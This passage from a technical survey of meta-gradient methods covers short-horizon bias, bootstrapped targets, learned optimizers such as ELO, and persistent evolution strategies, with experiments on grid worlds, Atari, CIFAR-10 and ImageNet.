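The theorem compares the same $K$ updates from the same starting weights before and after the change to $\eta$, so it doesn't establish better performance at the end of training. It could hardly do so, because avoiding short-horizon bias sometimes means accepting a worse score at step $K$. It also doesn't show that targets several updates away, like those in the experiments, meet its condition.

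A corollary states that with a suitably scaled target and the same outer step size $\beta$, the bootstrapped update improves the $K$-step score at least as much as the ordinary one. In the one-weight example, this target is at 0 and the meta-gradient is $-180$ instead of $-90$. Doubling $\beta$ in the ordinary update would have the same effect. The ordinary meta-gradient gives the direction in which the $K$-step score improves fastest, so no other small change to $\eta$ of the same length improves the score more.

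### Can a biased rule produce a biased target?

The update rule that the outer loop is trying to improve produces most of the target. If that rule leads the learner to a bad state, matching the target can get the learner there faster.

Suppose a learned loss pulls the weight halfway toward a point $c$ at each update, while the true loss is still $\theta^2/2$. Let $c = 2$ and $\theta_0 = 1$. One update gives $\theta_1 = 1.5$, and ten more bring the weight almost to 2. If the target is this final weight, the outer loop raises $c$, moving it further from the true minimum at 0. Adding a final gradient step of size ½ on the true loss moves the target to about 1, and the outer loop correctly lowers $c$. But with a final step of only 0.1, the target is about 1.8 and $c$ still rises. The final step corrects the bias only if it is large enough to outweigh the learned updates between $\theta_1$ and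 the target. With $L=1$ there are no such updates, so even a step of 0.1 would lower $c$.

Matching can also go wrong without the final step. A learned step size of zero gives a perfect match, because the learner and its target never move.

The experiments confirm that the final step matters. When Flennerhag and colleagues used the learned rule for all $L$ updates of the target, a feedback loop in their grid world drove the exploration bonus to its maximum and performance collapsed. Performance also got worse on the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*. But the final step can't correct the bias if the outer loop uses the wrong value function, as in Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre's experiment.

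### A grid world whose rewards swap

The first experiment used a room similar to Vuorio and colleagues' 5-by-5 one, but the two objects' rewards swapped only every 100,000 steps, and the agent received a reward of −0.04 for every move that didn't reach an object. The agent had no memory, so it had to explore again after each swap. It updated its weights every 16 steps, and a small network used the average rewards from the last ten batches to set the weight of the agent's entropy bonus. Each method had 50 runs of up to 10 million steps.

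Both kinds of meta-gradient beat the best fixed bonus, but the ordinary kind did so only if its outer objective also rewarded entropy. Otherwise, it kept reducing the agent's randomness until the agent stopped adapting to the swaps, and a longer unroll gave no clear benefit. Bootstrapped meta-gradients failed in a similar way at $L = 1$, but with $K = 1$ and $L = 7$ the agent increased its exploration after each swap without any entropy term in the target. This setting also outperformed ordinary meta-gradients that differentiated through all eight updates.

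For a fixed total look-ahead, a larger $K$ worked better, but very long look-aheads slowed adaptation. Computing the target took almost no extra computation here, because the agent kept the extra updates as part of its training. Eight updates cover only 128 of the 100,000 steps between swaps. This was enough for the outer loop because the agent went through many swaps, and exploring after a drop in reward soon led to more reward.

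*Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (Luketina, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and varied the information given to the small network. The table shows the average total return over ten runs, on the paper's scale. An agent with the best fixed bonus scored 1.24.

| Information about recent training | Ordinary | Bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 1.32 |
| Rewards | 1.58 | 1.74 |
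| Rewards, value estimates and their errors | 1.62 | 1.79 |

When the bonus could not depend on recent rewards, it hardly changed after a swap, and the difference between the two kinds of meta-gradient was smaller than its standard error. Bootstrapping had a clear advantage only when the bonus could depend on recent rewards, so much of the gain in the original experiment probably came from that dependence. When the rewards swapped every 25,000 steps, no bootstrapped version beat a fixed bonus.

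### Learning how often to act at random

Flennerhag and colleagues also tuned ε in an ε-greedy agent, which ordinary meta-gradients can't easily do. Such an agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Since ε affects how the agent acts but does not appear in its loss, there is no derivative to take through the weight update.

The bootstrapped version adjusts the exploration rate ε to bring the agent's policy closer to a target policy, which always takes the best action according to the agent's value estimates $L$ updates later. Lowering ε does this when the current and later estimates agree on the best action, and raising ε does it when they disagree, so the agent explores more when its estimate of the best action is about to change. In the same grid world, this beat the best fixed ε. Luketina and colleagues later measured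 average returns of 0.58 with a fixed ε, 1.78 with a bootstrapped one, and 1.93 when ε also depended on recent rewards.

Results were less favorable in their second environment, which switched among randomly generated grid worlds. Without information about recent rewards, tuning ε gave no real improvement. With 1,000 possible worlds, the return was 11.71, compared with 12.03 for a fixed ε. Adding this information raised the return to 13.36.

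### Atari

The largest experiment started from the self-tuning actor-critic, which adjusts the settings in an agent's loss by looking one update ahead. Flennerhag and colleagues kept the agent's own update rule and changed only the outer objective. They trained on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames, with three runs per game. The table gives approximate median scores relative to human performance, all with $K=1$:

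| Outer objective | Median score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary meta-gradient | 350% |
| KL matching of the policy, $L = 1$ | 500% |
| The same, plus matching of the value function | 520% |
| The same, $L = 4$ | 610% |

In 2021, the last figure was a record for agents that don't learn a model of the game.

Most of the gain came from changes other than looking further ahead. At $L = 1$ the target uses the same data and gradient as the ordinary method, yet the median is already 150 points higher. Flennerhag and colleagues changed one component at a time and attributed about 45% of the total gain to RMSProp, the optimizer that takes the final step of the target and scales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradients. They attributed another 25% to the matching function and about 30% to the larger $L$. These shares could depend on the order of the changes, and the $L=4$ agents also had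 a tighter limit on gradient size, because they tended to crash without it.

The use of more data does not fully explain the gain from larger $L$. Each extra update of the target used a fresh sample of stored experience, but giving the $L = 1$ agents the same amount of additional stored experience in their outer objective lowered their scores. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, scores rose steadily with $L$, but reusing one batch for all the target's updates removed the benefit.

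Differentiating through more updates usually made scores worse. This comparison of $K$ with $L$ is confounded, because the additional $K$ updates also trained the agent on stored experience, while the program discarded the target after using it. Keeping the target as the agent's next weights failed completely on Atari, so a target can improve the settings without providing good weights to continue training from. Increasing $L$ was also faster than increasing $K$. For the main network, looking four updates ahead through the target was about twice as fast as differentiating through four updates.

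### Few-shot classification

In few-shot classification, a network learns new categories from a handful of examples. Flennerhag and colleagues compared their method with MAML, a standard approach that learns initial weights that can be adapted to a new task in a few gradient steps. Each task had five categories with five training images per category, and the network made ten updates on each test task.

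The best average accuracy was 64.9% with bootstrapping and 64.2% with MAML. Bootstrapping reached 63.8% after four hours of training, while MAML needed 11. But these results are weak evidence about short-horizon bias. MAML could also use $K = 10$, the full length of training on a test task, and did not improve significantly with it. The bootstrapped version never used more than $K = 5$, and with the largest training budgets it often did best with $L = 1$. Its advantage probably came from the matching function, which made the meta-gradients much less noisy.

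### Later uses and criticisms

*Learning Large-scale Neural Fields via Context Pruned Meta-Learning* (Tack, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to neural fields, which are networks that store a single image, video or sound by mapping coordinates to values. The outer loop learns initial weights from which a network can fit a new image quickly. To save memory, the first 16 updates use only the quarter of the pixels expected to help most. Five more updates on all the pixels then produce the target. The outer loop minimizes the reconstruction error plus the squared distance between the weights after the first 16 updates and the target.

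On photographs of faces, the full method reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40.60 decibels, compared with 38.28 for MAML. That difference also reflects the choice of pixels and the longer unroll that the saved memory allowed. A separate test gives direct evidence that the target has a benefit beyond the unroll. Without the target, networks did worse when they continued training past 16 updates on a new image, while with it they kept improving. This setting is easier than a learned reward because every update minimizes the true reconstruction error, so the target can't be based on a wrong objective. The 2021 theorem covers only the first $K$ updates, although Tack and colleagues cite it as guaranteeing improvement in this setting.

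The outer loop could minimize the distance by finding initial weights from which learning soon stalls, so that the extra updates change nothing. Tack and colleagues checked for this failure and found that the target always reconstructed images better than the weights after 16 updates did.

Flennerhag, Zahavy and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Meta-Gradients*, give the first proof that a version of the method converges. They treat the target as a guess about the next gradient, similar to the one that speeds up Nesterov's classical method. If the guesses are good enough, the error after $T$ updates shrinks like $1/T^2$, compared with $1/T$ for their ordinary meta-gradients. This result concerns the end of training, but it requires a convex loss and updates that depend linearly on the meta-parameters. The algorithm in the proof also averages the learner's weights and subtracts the influence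 of each previous guess. They suggest adding this subtraction to the standard method, which can diverge through feedback without it. When they tuned a separate learning rate for every weight of an ImageNet classifier, the optimistic version trained faster than ordinary meta-gradients.

*Acceleration in Policy Optimization* (2023) builds a related algorithm from the theory of policy improvement. It criticizes a 2021 method for working in weight space, an approach it calls less principled and lacking in guarantees. The description fits bootstrapped meta-gradients, although their KL version compares policies rather than weights.

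Some recent work still uses short look-aheads without such a target. *AMFT* (2025) trains language models by balancing imitation of good answers against exploration of new ones. It sets the balance with a one-update meta-gradient and acknowledges the "inherent myopia" of doing so. A second signal, based on the randomness of the model's outputs, helps keep training stable but doesn't extend the look-ahead. *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026) instead derives error bounds for less computationally demanding approximations to a $K$-update meta-gradient.

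## Longer unrolls: whole training runs and resumed training states

The direct way to avoid short-horizon bias is to differentiate the final score through every update of the run. This can take too much memory, but researchers have found several ways around that. The exact derivative is also often useless, which is a harder problem.

### Exact gradients that explode

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, write out the derivative for a single step size $\alpha$. If $g_i$ and $H_i$ are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at update $i$, then

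$$\frac{dF(\theta_T)}{d\alpha} = -\nabla F(\theta_T)^{\top} \sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\Big[\prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1}(I-\alpha H_j)\Big]\, g_i .$$

Changing the step size at update $i$ shifts the weights along $g_i$, and every later update multiplies that shift by a matrix $I - \alpha H_j$, the Jacobian of the update. Over 1,000 updates, a shift in a direction that these matrices stretch by 1% each time grows 21,000-fold, while a shift in a direction that they shrink by 1% each time almost disappears.

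A one-weight example shows what this does to the outer loop. Let the training loss be $(\theta^2-1)^2/4$, which has valleys at $-1$ and $1$ and a hilltop between them at 0. Training starts at $\theta_0 = 2$, and the score $(\theta_T - 1)^2/2$ favors the valley on the right. The first update moves the weight to $2 - 6\alpha$, so a step size of exactly 1/3 puts it on the hilltop, where each later update multiplies any shift by 4/3. The meta-gradients are:

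| Updates | $\alpha = 0.30$ | $\alpha = 1/3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 80 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 1,419 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 447,000 |

After 40 updates, a step size $\alpha$ of 0.3332 leads to the right valley and one of 0.3334 to the left. The score now has a cliff between these values and is nearly flat on both sides. The meta-gradient is practically zero on the flat parts. On the cliff it has the correct sign, but it is so large that an outer loop with a step size of 0.001 would change $\alpha$ by 447.

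Averaging the score over nearby step sizes turns the cliff into a slope. If $\alpha$ varies randomly around 1/3 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the averaged score has a slope of about 80, however long the run. Backpropagation estimates this slope very badly because nearly all sampled step sizes give a meta-gradient of zero, while a rare few give one in the hundreds of thousands. ES uses only the scores, which lie between 0 and 2, so its noise stays bounded.

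Metz and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a learned optimizer. Early on, the variance of the backpropagated meta-gradient was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of ES. Later it was about twenty orders of magnitude higher. They therefore computed both and weighted each by the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat g = \frac{\hat g_{\text{BP}}/\sigma^2_{\text{BP}} + \hat g_{\text{ES}}/\sigma^2_{\text{ES}}}{1/\sigma^2_{\text{BP}} + 1/\sigma^2_{\text{ES}}}.$$

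This let them train the optimizer on runs of 10,000 updates. The optimizer trained its target tasks, small image classifiers, faster than well-tuned standard optimizers did, even in wall-clock time.

Their paper also shows why such lengths matter. They tuned Adam's learning rate on MNIST, starting from a nearly optimal 0.001, in runs of 10,000 updates that differed only in window length. Short windows lowered the learning rate and made the loss worse, while windows of 1,000 or 10,000 updates raised it and improved the loss. The first windows produced large meta-gradients toward a higher learning rate, and the later ones produced small meta-gradients toward a lower one. With short windows, the many late ones outweighed the few early ones, so the summed meta-gradient wrongly pointed toward a lower learning rate.

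The explosion can happen without random mini-batches. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on one fixed batch and still found that the score became jagged as the unroll grew. The variance of the meta-gradient over small random changes to the optimizer's weights grew exponentially with the unroll at some settings and only modestly at others. They chose the most striking of ten random starting points and directions, so this is not the typical case. A very small step size avoids the problem, but they note that optimization usually moves toward the unstable settings.

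### Saving memory without cutting the run

Maclaurin and colleagues proposed reversible training in 2015. It stores no history and recomputes the earlier weights by running training backward. With momentum $\mu$, an update is

$$v' = \mu v - \alpha g(\theta), \qquad \theta' = \theta + v',$$

and the program can undo it with

$$\theta = \theta' - v', \qquad v = \frac{v' + \alpha g(\theta)}{\mu}.$$

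Dividing by $\mu$ magnifies rounding errors, by about 38,000-fold over 100 updates at $\mu = 0.9$. Plain SGD has $\mu = 0$, so it can't be reversed this way. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) adds that current reversible methods need a fixed-precision number format, which large-scale training doesn't support.

Forward-mode differentiation updates the derivatives alongside the weights during training, so the computation and memory it needs grow with the number of meta-parameters. Micaelli and Storkey (2020) reduced that number by sharing settings between neighboring updates. For a run of 10,000 updates, ten step sizes that each cover 1,000 updates require ten derivatives, each as large as the network, instead of the 10,000 needed for a separate step size at every update. Sharing also averages out some of the noise in the meta-gradients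 of individual updates. It doesn't help with a learned loss, whose thousands of weights already apply to every update.

Engstrom and colleagues avoid both limits with an algorithm called REPLAY, which recomputes earlier states by repeating parts of training. It divides the run into $k$ segments and saves only the state at the start of each. To go backward, it takes the last segment, trains through it again, divides it into $k$ smaller segments, and so on until it has $k$ consecutive states in memory. It differentiates through those, deletes them and moves to the stretch before. For a run of $T$ updates, the costs are

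$$\text{states in memory} = O(k\log_k T), \qquad \text{training runs} = 1 + \log_k T.$$

For $T = 4{,}096$, $k = 16$ requires roughly 48 stored states and four training runs, while $k = 2$ requires roughly 24 states and 13 runs. Storing every state would take 4,096. The backward pass adds more computation, because differentiating through a gradient step takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

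Repeating a segment must give exactly the same states, so REPLAY fixes the order of the data and every other random choice. The result is the exact meta-gradient of one particular run.

### Making training smooth enough

REPLAY solves the memory problem, but meta-gradients can still explode. When Engstrom and colleagues applied it to standard training routines, the meta-gradients were often infinite, so they changed the routine rather than the estimator.

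Their test for a suitable routine takes three training runs. They choose a random direction in the space of meta-parameters and train once at the starting point, once a small step along that direction, and once two steps along it. Call the resulting weights $\theta^{(0)}$, $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$. The empirical metasmoothness is

$$\hat S = \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\theta^{(1)}_i-\theta^{(0)}_i\big)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\theta^{(2)}_i-\theta^{(1)}_i\big), \qquad d_i = \big|\theta^{(2)}_i-\theta^{(0)}_i\big|.$$

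The measure is 1 if every weight moves in the same direction on both steps, and it falls toward $-1$ as more of them reverse direction. In the one-weight example, it would not detect a cliff between the second and third runs if the weight kept moving the same way, so a high value at one point does not rule out a cliff. In practice, the measure predicted well how much meta-gradients could change a network's loss.

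For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the researchers tried combinations of changes to the training routine and kept the one with the highest metasmoothness. Metasmoothness increased with wider networks, a scaled-down final output, and normalization layers placed before the activation functions instead of after. The smoothest routines were slightly less accurate than the best ones.

An outer loop that needs a special training routine might find settings that work only with that routine. In one experiment that addresses this, the outer loop altered 2.5% of the training images to make the classifier worse, which cut its accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. Training on the same images with an ordinary, non-smooth routine cut accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%, so most of the effect carried over.

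### Choosing data and a schedule by the final result

In most of their experiments, Engstrom and colleagues choose training data. The meta-parameters are the number of copies of each example. These must be whole numbers, so the program gets a derivative by adding a tiny weight to every example at one chosen update and following its effect to the end of training. An example becomes a candidate for an extra copy if more weight on it would lower the final loss, and a candidate for removing a copy if more weight would raise the loss. The program then changes a random fraction of the counts and trains again. This method covers the full horizon only from the chosen update onward, and it assumes that an example's effect at that update is representative of the whole run.

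On the smallest version of DataComp, a contest in selecting image-caption pairs, the method improved on the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had improved on using random data. The researchers also used the method to select examples for teaching Gemma-2B, a small language model, to follow instructions. Training on the selected examples instead of all the data raised accuracy from 35.2% to 36.7% on a set of reasoning tasks and from 41.2% to 42.5% on a test of general knowledge. The method adjusted 270,679 counts to fit a handful of target examples and showed signs of overfitting.

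The learning-rate experiment bears more directly on short-horizon bias. The schedule for a CIFAR-10 classifier was a line through evenly spaced points, and the outer loop adjusted the learning rate at each point according to its effect on the loss at the end of training. Starting from a flat schedule, the outer loop made 50 adjustments and reached a schedule that matched the best of more than 1,000 hand-designed ones, which rise to a peak and then fall. On the same dataset, Wu and colleagues' outer loop, which looked ahead five updates, had cut the step size almost to zero.

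The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because a thousand grid-search runs can run in parallel while the 50 adjustments must be made one after another. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using the method for a few well-studied settings. They consider it more promising when there are too many settings for a grid search, such as a separate learning rate for each layer.

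### When a longer horizon doesn't pay

With a fixed budget, a longer horizon leaves room for fewer adjustments. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato, 2021) describes a method that tuned the learning rate, momentum and weight decay of small networks during a single run. It adjusted these settings after every ten updates by looking back over the last five. An appendix compares an exact version of this five-update method with much longer look-backs. The longer version restarted training after each adjustment, except in the 10,000-update runs, where it looked back 200 updates within one run. The table gives the average test loss over many random starting settings.

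| Task (length of run) | Adjustments, short | Adjustments, long | Loss, short | Loss, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (200) | 20 | 30 | 30 | 14 |
| Kin8nm, loss × 1,000 (200) | 20 | 30 | 52 | 32 |
| Power (200) | 20 | 30 | 100 | 49 |
| Fashion-MNIST (1,000) | 100 | 50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST (10,000) | 1,000 | 50 | 0.386 | 0.400 |
| Energy (4,000) | 400 | 30 | 0.93 | 5.2 |

Energy, Kin8nm and Power are small tables of numbers, and Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing images. Differentiating through the whole run clearly helped on the tables when runs were short, but it took 30 times the computation. On Fashion-MNIST, it took 50 times the computation and didn't help. Clarke and colleagues speculate that the simple datasets resemble Wu and colleagues' quadratic, while a network on Fashion-MNIST has many local optima of similar quality. They suggest that the outer loop can still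 get stuck in one of these optima after the bias is removed.

A simpler explanation may be the number of adjustments, since the long look-back did better only where it also made more of them. Each adjustment could change the learning rate by roughly 12%, so 20 adjustments could multiply it by about 10 and 30 by about 32. Starting learning rates ranged from a millionth to a tenth, and the best value for Energy was around a tenth. Many runs therefore could not have reached a good learning rate in 30 adjustments, but 400 were more than enough. Clarke and colleagues also attribute the poor result on the 4,000-update runs to too few adjustments.

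Restarting also gives the long version an advantage on short runs, since its last network trains with tuned settings from the beginning, while the short version spends much of its only run at bad settings. The table is therefore weaker evidence about short-horizon bias than it seems, but it does show that many biased adjustments can work better than a few accurate ones.

### Running to the end but differentiating the last steps

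In *PERK*, a language model reads a long document by taking four gradient steps on a small adapter, then answers questions without seeing the document again. The outer loop learns the adapter's initial weights. As a compromise, it always runs all four steps and scores the answers at the end, but differentiates through only the last one or two steps, depending on the document's length.

The paper tests this with a 0.5-billion-weight model on documents of about 1,000 tokens, where each question depends on one fact. Accuracy was 100% when the program differentiated through at least the last two of the four steps, 98.8% with only the last step and 92.4% with none. The initial weights get a meta-gradient even when the program differentiates through no steps, because they carry through to the final weights. A learned loss would get no meta-gradient in that case, because it affects the weights only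 through the updates.

Scores of 100% can hide a difference, so harder questions might reveal a larger one. But *PERK* has little short-horizon bias, because it always scores the learner at the end of its whole run, which is only four updates long.

### Why fresh starts over-train the early steps

Learned optimizers have the opposite problem, because they must work for tens of thousands of updates. Huang and colleagues address it with ELO (efficient long-horizon learning, July 2026), which grew out of a 2025 workshop paper on a method called LoLO.

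A common recipe starts every practice run from fresh weights and picks its length at random between 100 and 2,000 updates, with shorter lengths more likely. Under the usual distribution, half the runs end before update 450. The first 100 updates receive about 16% of the computation, as much as updates 1,001 to 2,000. Huang and colleagues test the optimizers on language models that train for more than 18,000 updates.

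ELO's resume buffer is a saved training state. After each practice run, the program saves the learner as it was at the update with the lowest loss, usually just before training stalled or diverged. The next run starts from this state with a probability of 80%, and otherwise from fresh weights. The longest chain of resumed runs reached update 91,221 when the probability of resuming was 90%, and update 5,153 when it was 10%.

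### Learning from an expert first

Using the buffer alone made the optimizer's training unstable. An untrained optimizer makes errors that build up over a long run, and learning from the bad states that result gives large, noisy meta-gradients. ELO therefore begins by imitating a good hand-designed optimizer, called the expert.

At outer step $t$, let $\alpha_t$ be a number that rises from 0 to 1 over the course of training. The learner's next weights are a mixture of the two optimizers' results, with weight $1-\alpha_t$ on the expert's and $\alpha_t$ on the learned optimizer's. The outer loss shifts in the same proportion from imitation to the learner's actual loss:

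$$\mathcal L = (1-\alpha_t)\big[0.7\,(1-\cos\phi) + 0.3\,\big|\lVert\Delta_E\rVert - \lVert\Delta_O\rVert\big|\big] + \alpha_t\,\mathcal L_{\text{task}}.$$

Here $\Delta_E$ and $\Delta_O$ are the updates that the expert and the learned optimizer propose, and $\phi$ is the angle between them. Scoring direction and size separately worked better than penalizing the squared difference.

The imitation term compares one update at a time, but it isn't greedy in the way a one-step loss is, because engineers have chosen the experts by how well long runs turn out. An optimizer that copies the experts therefore benefits from some of what engineers learned from those runs.

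In tests on a 30-million-weight language model, imitation alone substantially improved the learned optimizer. Adding the buffer improved it further, and this additional benefit grew later in training, where a longer horizon should help.

### Results and cost

Huang and colleagues applied ELO to two learned optimizers. The first, small_fc, is a small network that handles each weight separately, and it learned from Adam. The second, Celo2, also adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, and it learned from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer that does the same. The table shows ImageNet accuracy, in percent, after 50,000 updates. The curriculum version of small_fc was trained on runs that gradually lengthened to 10,000 updates, with some imitation.

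| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| small_fc | 65.3 | 32.1 |
| small_fc, curriculum | 71.9 | 67.7 |
| small_fc, ELO | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Celo2 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Celo2, ELO | 76.1 | 76.4 |

ELO greatly improved small_fc, which had nearly failed on the vision transformer, but improved Celo2 by only about half a point or less. The image experiments did not include Muon.

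On language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, Celo2 trained with ELO reached a lower loss than both AdamW and Muon. Huang and colleagues chose the 80% resume probability based on results from the 124-million-weight model, which slightly favors ELO there. At 1.3 billion weights, Muon did best, though ELO still improved on ordinary Celo2. Model size is the likelier reason ELO fell behind Muon, since the learned optimizers were trained only on tiny networks. Training length can't explain it, because the two larger models trained for almost the same number of updates, 19,074 and 19,274.

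ELO took little compute. On one H100 chip, it ran for 4 hours 23 minutes for small_fc and 6 hours 25 minutes for Celo2, compared with 3 hours 14 minutes and 5 hours 11 minutes for the usual recipe.

### Does resuming remove the bias?

Starting from a saved state changes which updates the optimizer is trained on, and this alone can fix some failures. For example, small_fc receives the number of the current update as an input, in several scaled forms. If none of the runs used to train it go beyond update 2,000, some of these inputs will take values at update 19,000 that never occurred in its training.

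Resuming from a saved training state doesn't by itself give the outer loop information about how an early decision affected a late result. If the outer loop backpropagated through only the next 50 updates, the optimizer would be trained on late stages of training but would still learn to favor short-term gains there.

ELO avoids this by using persistent evolution strategies (PES), an estimator that keeps a running record of earlier perturbations so that later losses can be attributed to them. The buffer saves this record along with the weights. Huang and colleagues argue that the estimates therefore remain unbiased, assuming a quadratic loss, as the original PES proof also does.

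Their argument doesn't account for how the buffer chooses its states. The buffer keeps the point with the lowest loss, which depends partly on the perturbations, so the saved record is no longer a random sample and estimates based on it could be skewed. The choice is also greedy, since a state with a slightly higher loss may be better placed for the rest of training, as the noisy quadratic showed.

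The length of the chains also limits the horizon. Practice runs average 1,050 updates, and each has an 80% chance of continuing. Even if every run saved its last state, only about 2% of the chains would reach the 19,000 updates of the larger language models, so most decisions early in a chain are never judged by results that late.

To separate the two effects, one could train a version of ELO that resumes from the same states but erases the record of perturbations each time. If this version did as well as the original, the benefit would come from training on late updates; if it did worse, the longer horizon of the estimates would matter too. Huang and colleagues' ablations remove the buffer or the expert, but always keep the record.

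## Persistent evolution strategies: short unrolls without truncation bias

The record of perturbations that ELO saves comes from persistent evolution strategies (PES), which Vicol and colleagues introduced in 2021. PES adjusts the meta-parameters after every short unroll, as truncated methods do, but unlike them it also accounts for effects that appear many unrolls later. Because it is a form of ES, it needs no derivatives of the learner's updates. Its main weakness is noise, which two follow-up papers reduced in 2023.

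### One copy of the meta-parameters for each unroll

A training run consists of $M$ unrolls of $K$ updates each, and $L_m$ is the loss in unroll $m$. The learner uses the same meta-parameters $\eta$ throughout, but the derivation gives each unroll its own copy, $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_M$. $L_m$ can depend on copies 1 to $m$, because the learner's weights carry the effects of earlier updates forward, but not on later copies.

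A change in $\eta$ changes every copy at once, so the derivative of the total loss $L$ is a sum over the copies:

$$\frac{dL}{d\eta} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \eta_j}.$$

ES can estimate each term. If the program adds an independent random perturbation $\epsilon_j$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to each copy, the derivative for copy $j$ is approximately the average of $\epsilon_j L/\sigma^2$. Summing over the copies gives

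$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_M)(L_1 + \dots + L_M)\big].$$

Some of these products contribute only noise. For instance, $L_2$ can't depend on $\epsilon_3$, and $\epsilon_3$ averages zero, so $\epsilon_3 L_2$ averages zero too. Leaving out all such products gives the PES estimator:

$$g^{\text{PES}} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{M} \xi_m L_m\Big], \qquad \xi_m = \epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_m.$$

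The program multiplies each loss by the sum of all the perturbations so far, since any of them may have affected that loss. At the end of unroll $m$, it can compute the $m$th term and adjust $\eta$ right away.

### Two changes to truncated ES

Truncated ES keeps one saved learner. In each unroll, it makes $N$ copies of the learner, trains each for $K$ updates with a different perturbation of $\eta$, and multiplies each copy's loss by its perturbation. It then discards the copies, trains the saved learner for $K$ updates with the unperturbed $\eta$, and adjusts $\eta$.

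PES changes this procedure in two ways:

- Each perturbed learner keeps its own weights and continues from them in the next unroll.
- The program keeps a running total of each learner's perturbations, and multiplies the loss by this total instead of by the latest perturbation.

When a training run ends, the program resets the weights and the totals. As in ordinary ES, the perturbations come in pairs of opposite sign.

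A two-step example shows why both changes are necessary. Let $\eta$ be a single number. The first unroll leaves the learner in the state $\eta$ and has a loss of $\eta$. The second unroll has a loss of $-3$ times that state. The total loss is $\eta - 3\eta = -2\eta$, so the true gradient is $-2$ and the outer loop should raise $\eta$.

Truncated ES correctly estimates a gradient of $+1$ in the first unroll. In the second, every copy starts from the same saved state, so the new perturbations don't affect the loss and the estimate is 0. The total is $+1$, so the outer loop lowers $\eta$.

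With PES, a perturbed learner enters the second unroll in the state $\eta + \epsilon_1$, and its loss is $-3(\eta+\epsilon_1)$. The average of $(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2)$ times this loss is $-3\sigma^2$, and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives $-3$. The total is $1 - 3 = -2$, as it should be. Either change alone would leave the estimate at $+1$:

| Method | First unroll | Second unroll | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
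| Truncated ES | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Learners keep their weights, latest perturbation only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared saved learner, perturbations add up | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| PES | 1 | −3 | −2 |

### What "unbiased" covers

On average, PES gives the gradient of a smoothed objective, the loss averaged over random perturbations in every unroll. This equals the gradient of the original objective if the total loss is a quadratic function of all the copies of $\eta$, because subtracting the losses of a pair cancels the squared terms and leaves only the linear ones.

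A quadratic training loss does not meet this condition. For a learner with one weight, a training loss of $\theta^2/2$ and a tunable step size $\eta$, the final loss is $\theta_0^2(1-\eta)^{2T}/2$, a polynomial of degree $2T$ in $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and 50 unrolls of one update each, the smoothed gradient has the right sign but is about seven times as large as the true one.

Smoothing often helps, though. Vicol and colleagues tuned a learning-rate schedule for a small regression problem with many local minima, using runs of 100 updates and unrolls of 10. Tuning with exact derivatives, carried forward through the whole run, has no truncation bias, but it got stuck on the jagged objective. Truncated ES smooths the objective and made more progress, but its bias still led to a poor schedule. PES found a much better schedule.

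### Changing the meta-parameters during a run

The proof also assumes that $\eta$ stays fixed for the whole run, but short unrolls are meant to change it more often. Changing $\eta$ during the run causes hysteresis, meaning that the learner's weights and the accumulated perturbations still reflect its old values.

Suppose $\eta$ starts at 1, and the second loss in the example is half the square of the state instead of $-3$ times the state. After the first unroll, the gradient is $+1$, so the outer loop, with a step size of 0.1, lowers $\eta$ to 0.9. The derivative of the second loss is now 0.9, but PES gives 1 on average because the learners are still in states near 1. A smaller outer step reduces this error but slows the outer loop. Only completing a full run before each adjustment eliminates the error.

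Short-term effects can also push $\eta$ back and forth within a run. In the original example, the first unroll moves $\eta$ down by 0.1 and the second moves it up by 0.3. Only the sum over the run follows the true gradient. *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies* (Li, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by running many learners at different points in their training, so each adjustment averages over early and late unrolls.

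Like the earlier proofs, their theory leaves out hysteresis, but they saw little effect from it in their experiments. It may matter more for ELO, because the longest chains of resumed runs span dozens of practice runs while the learned optimizer keeps changing.

### How the noise grows

By unroll $m$, $\xi_m$ is the sum of $m$ independent perturbations. If the latest loss depends mainly on a few of them, the others add only noise.

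Vicol and colleagues derive the variance of PES under several assumptions about how the unrolls are related. If each loss depends only on the current unroll and the gradients of different unrolls are unrelated, the variance grows in proportion to the number of unrolls. If the gradients are identical, the variance falls toward half that of a single full-length unroll. They also report that the variance shrinks like $1/M$ when every loss depends equally on all the unrolls so far, but their derivation omits a factor of the number of meta-parameters from one group of terms. With this factor restored, the variance levels off at about two thirds of the full-length value.

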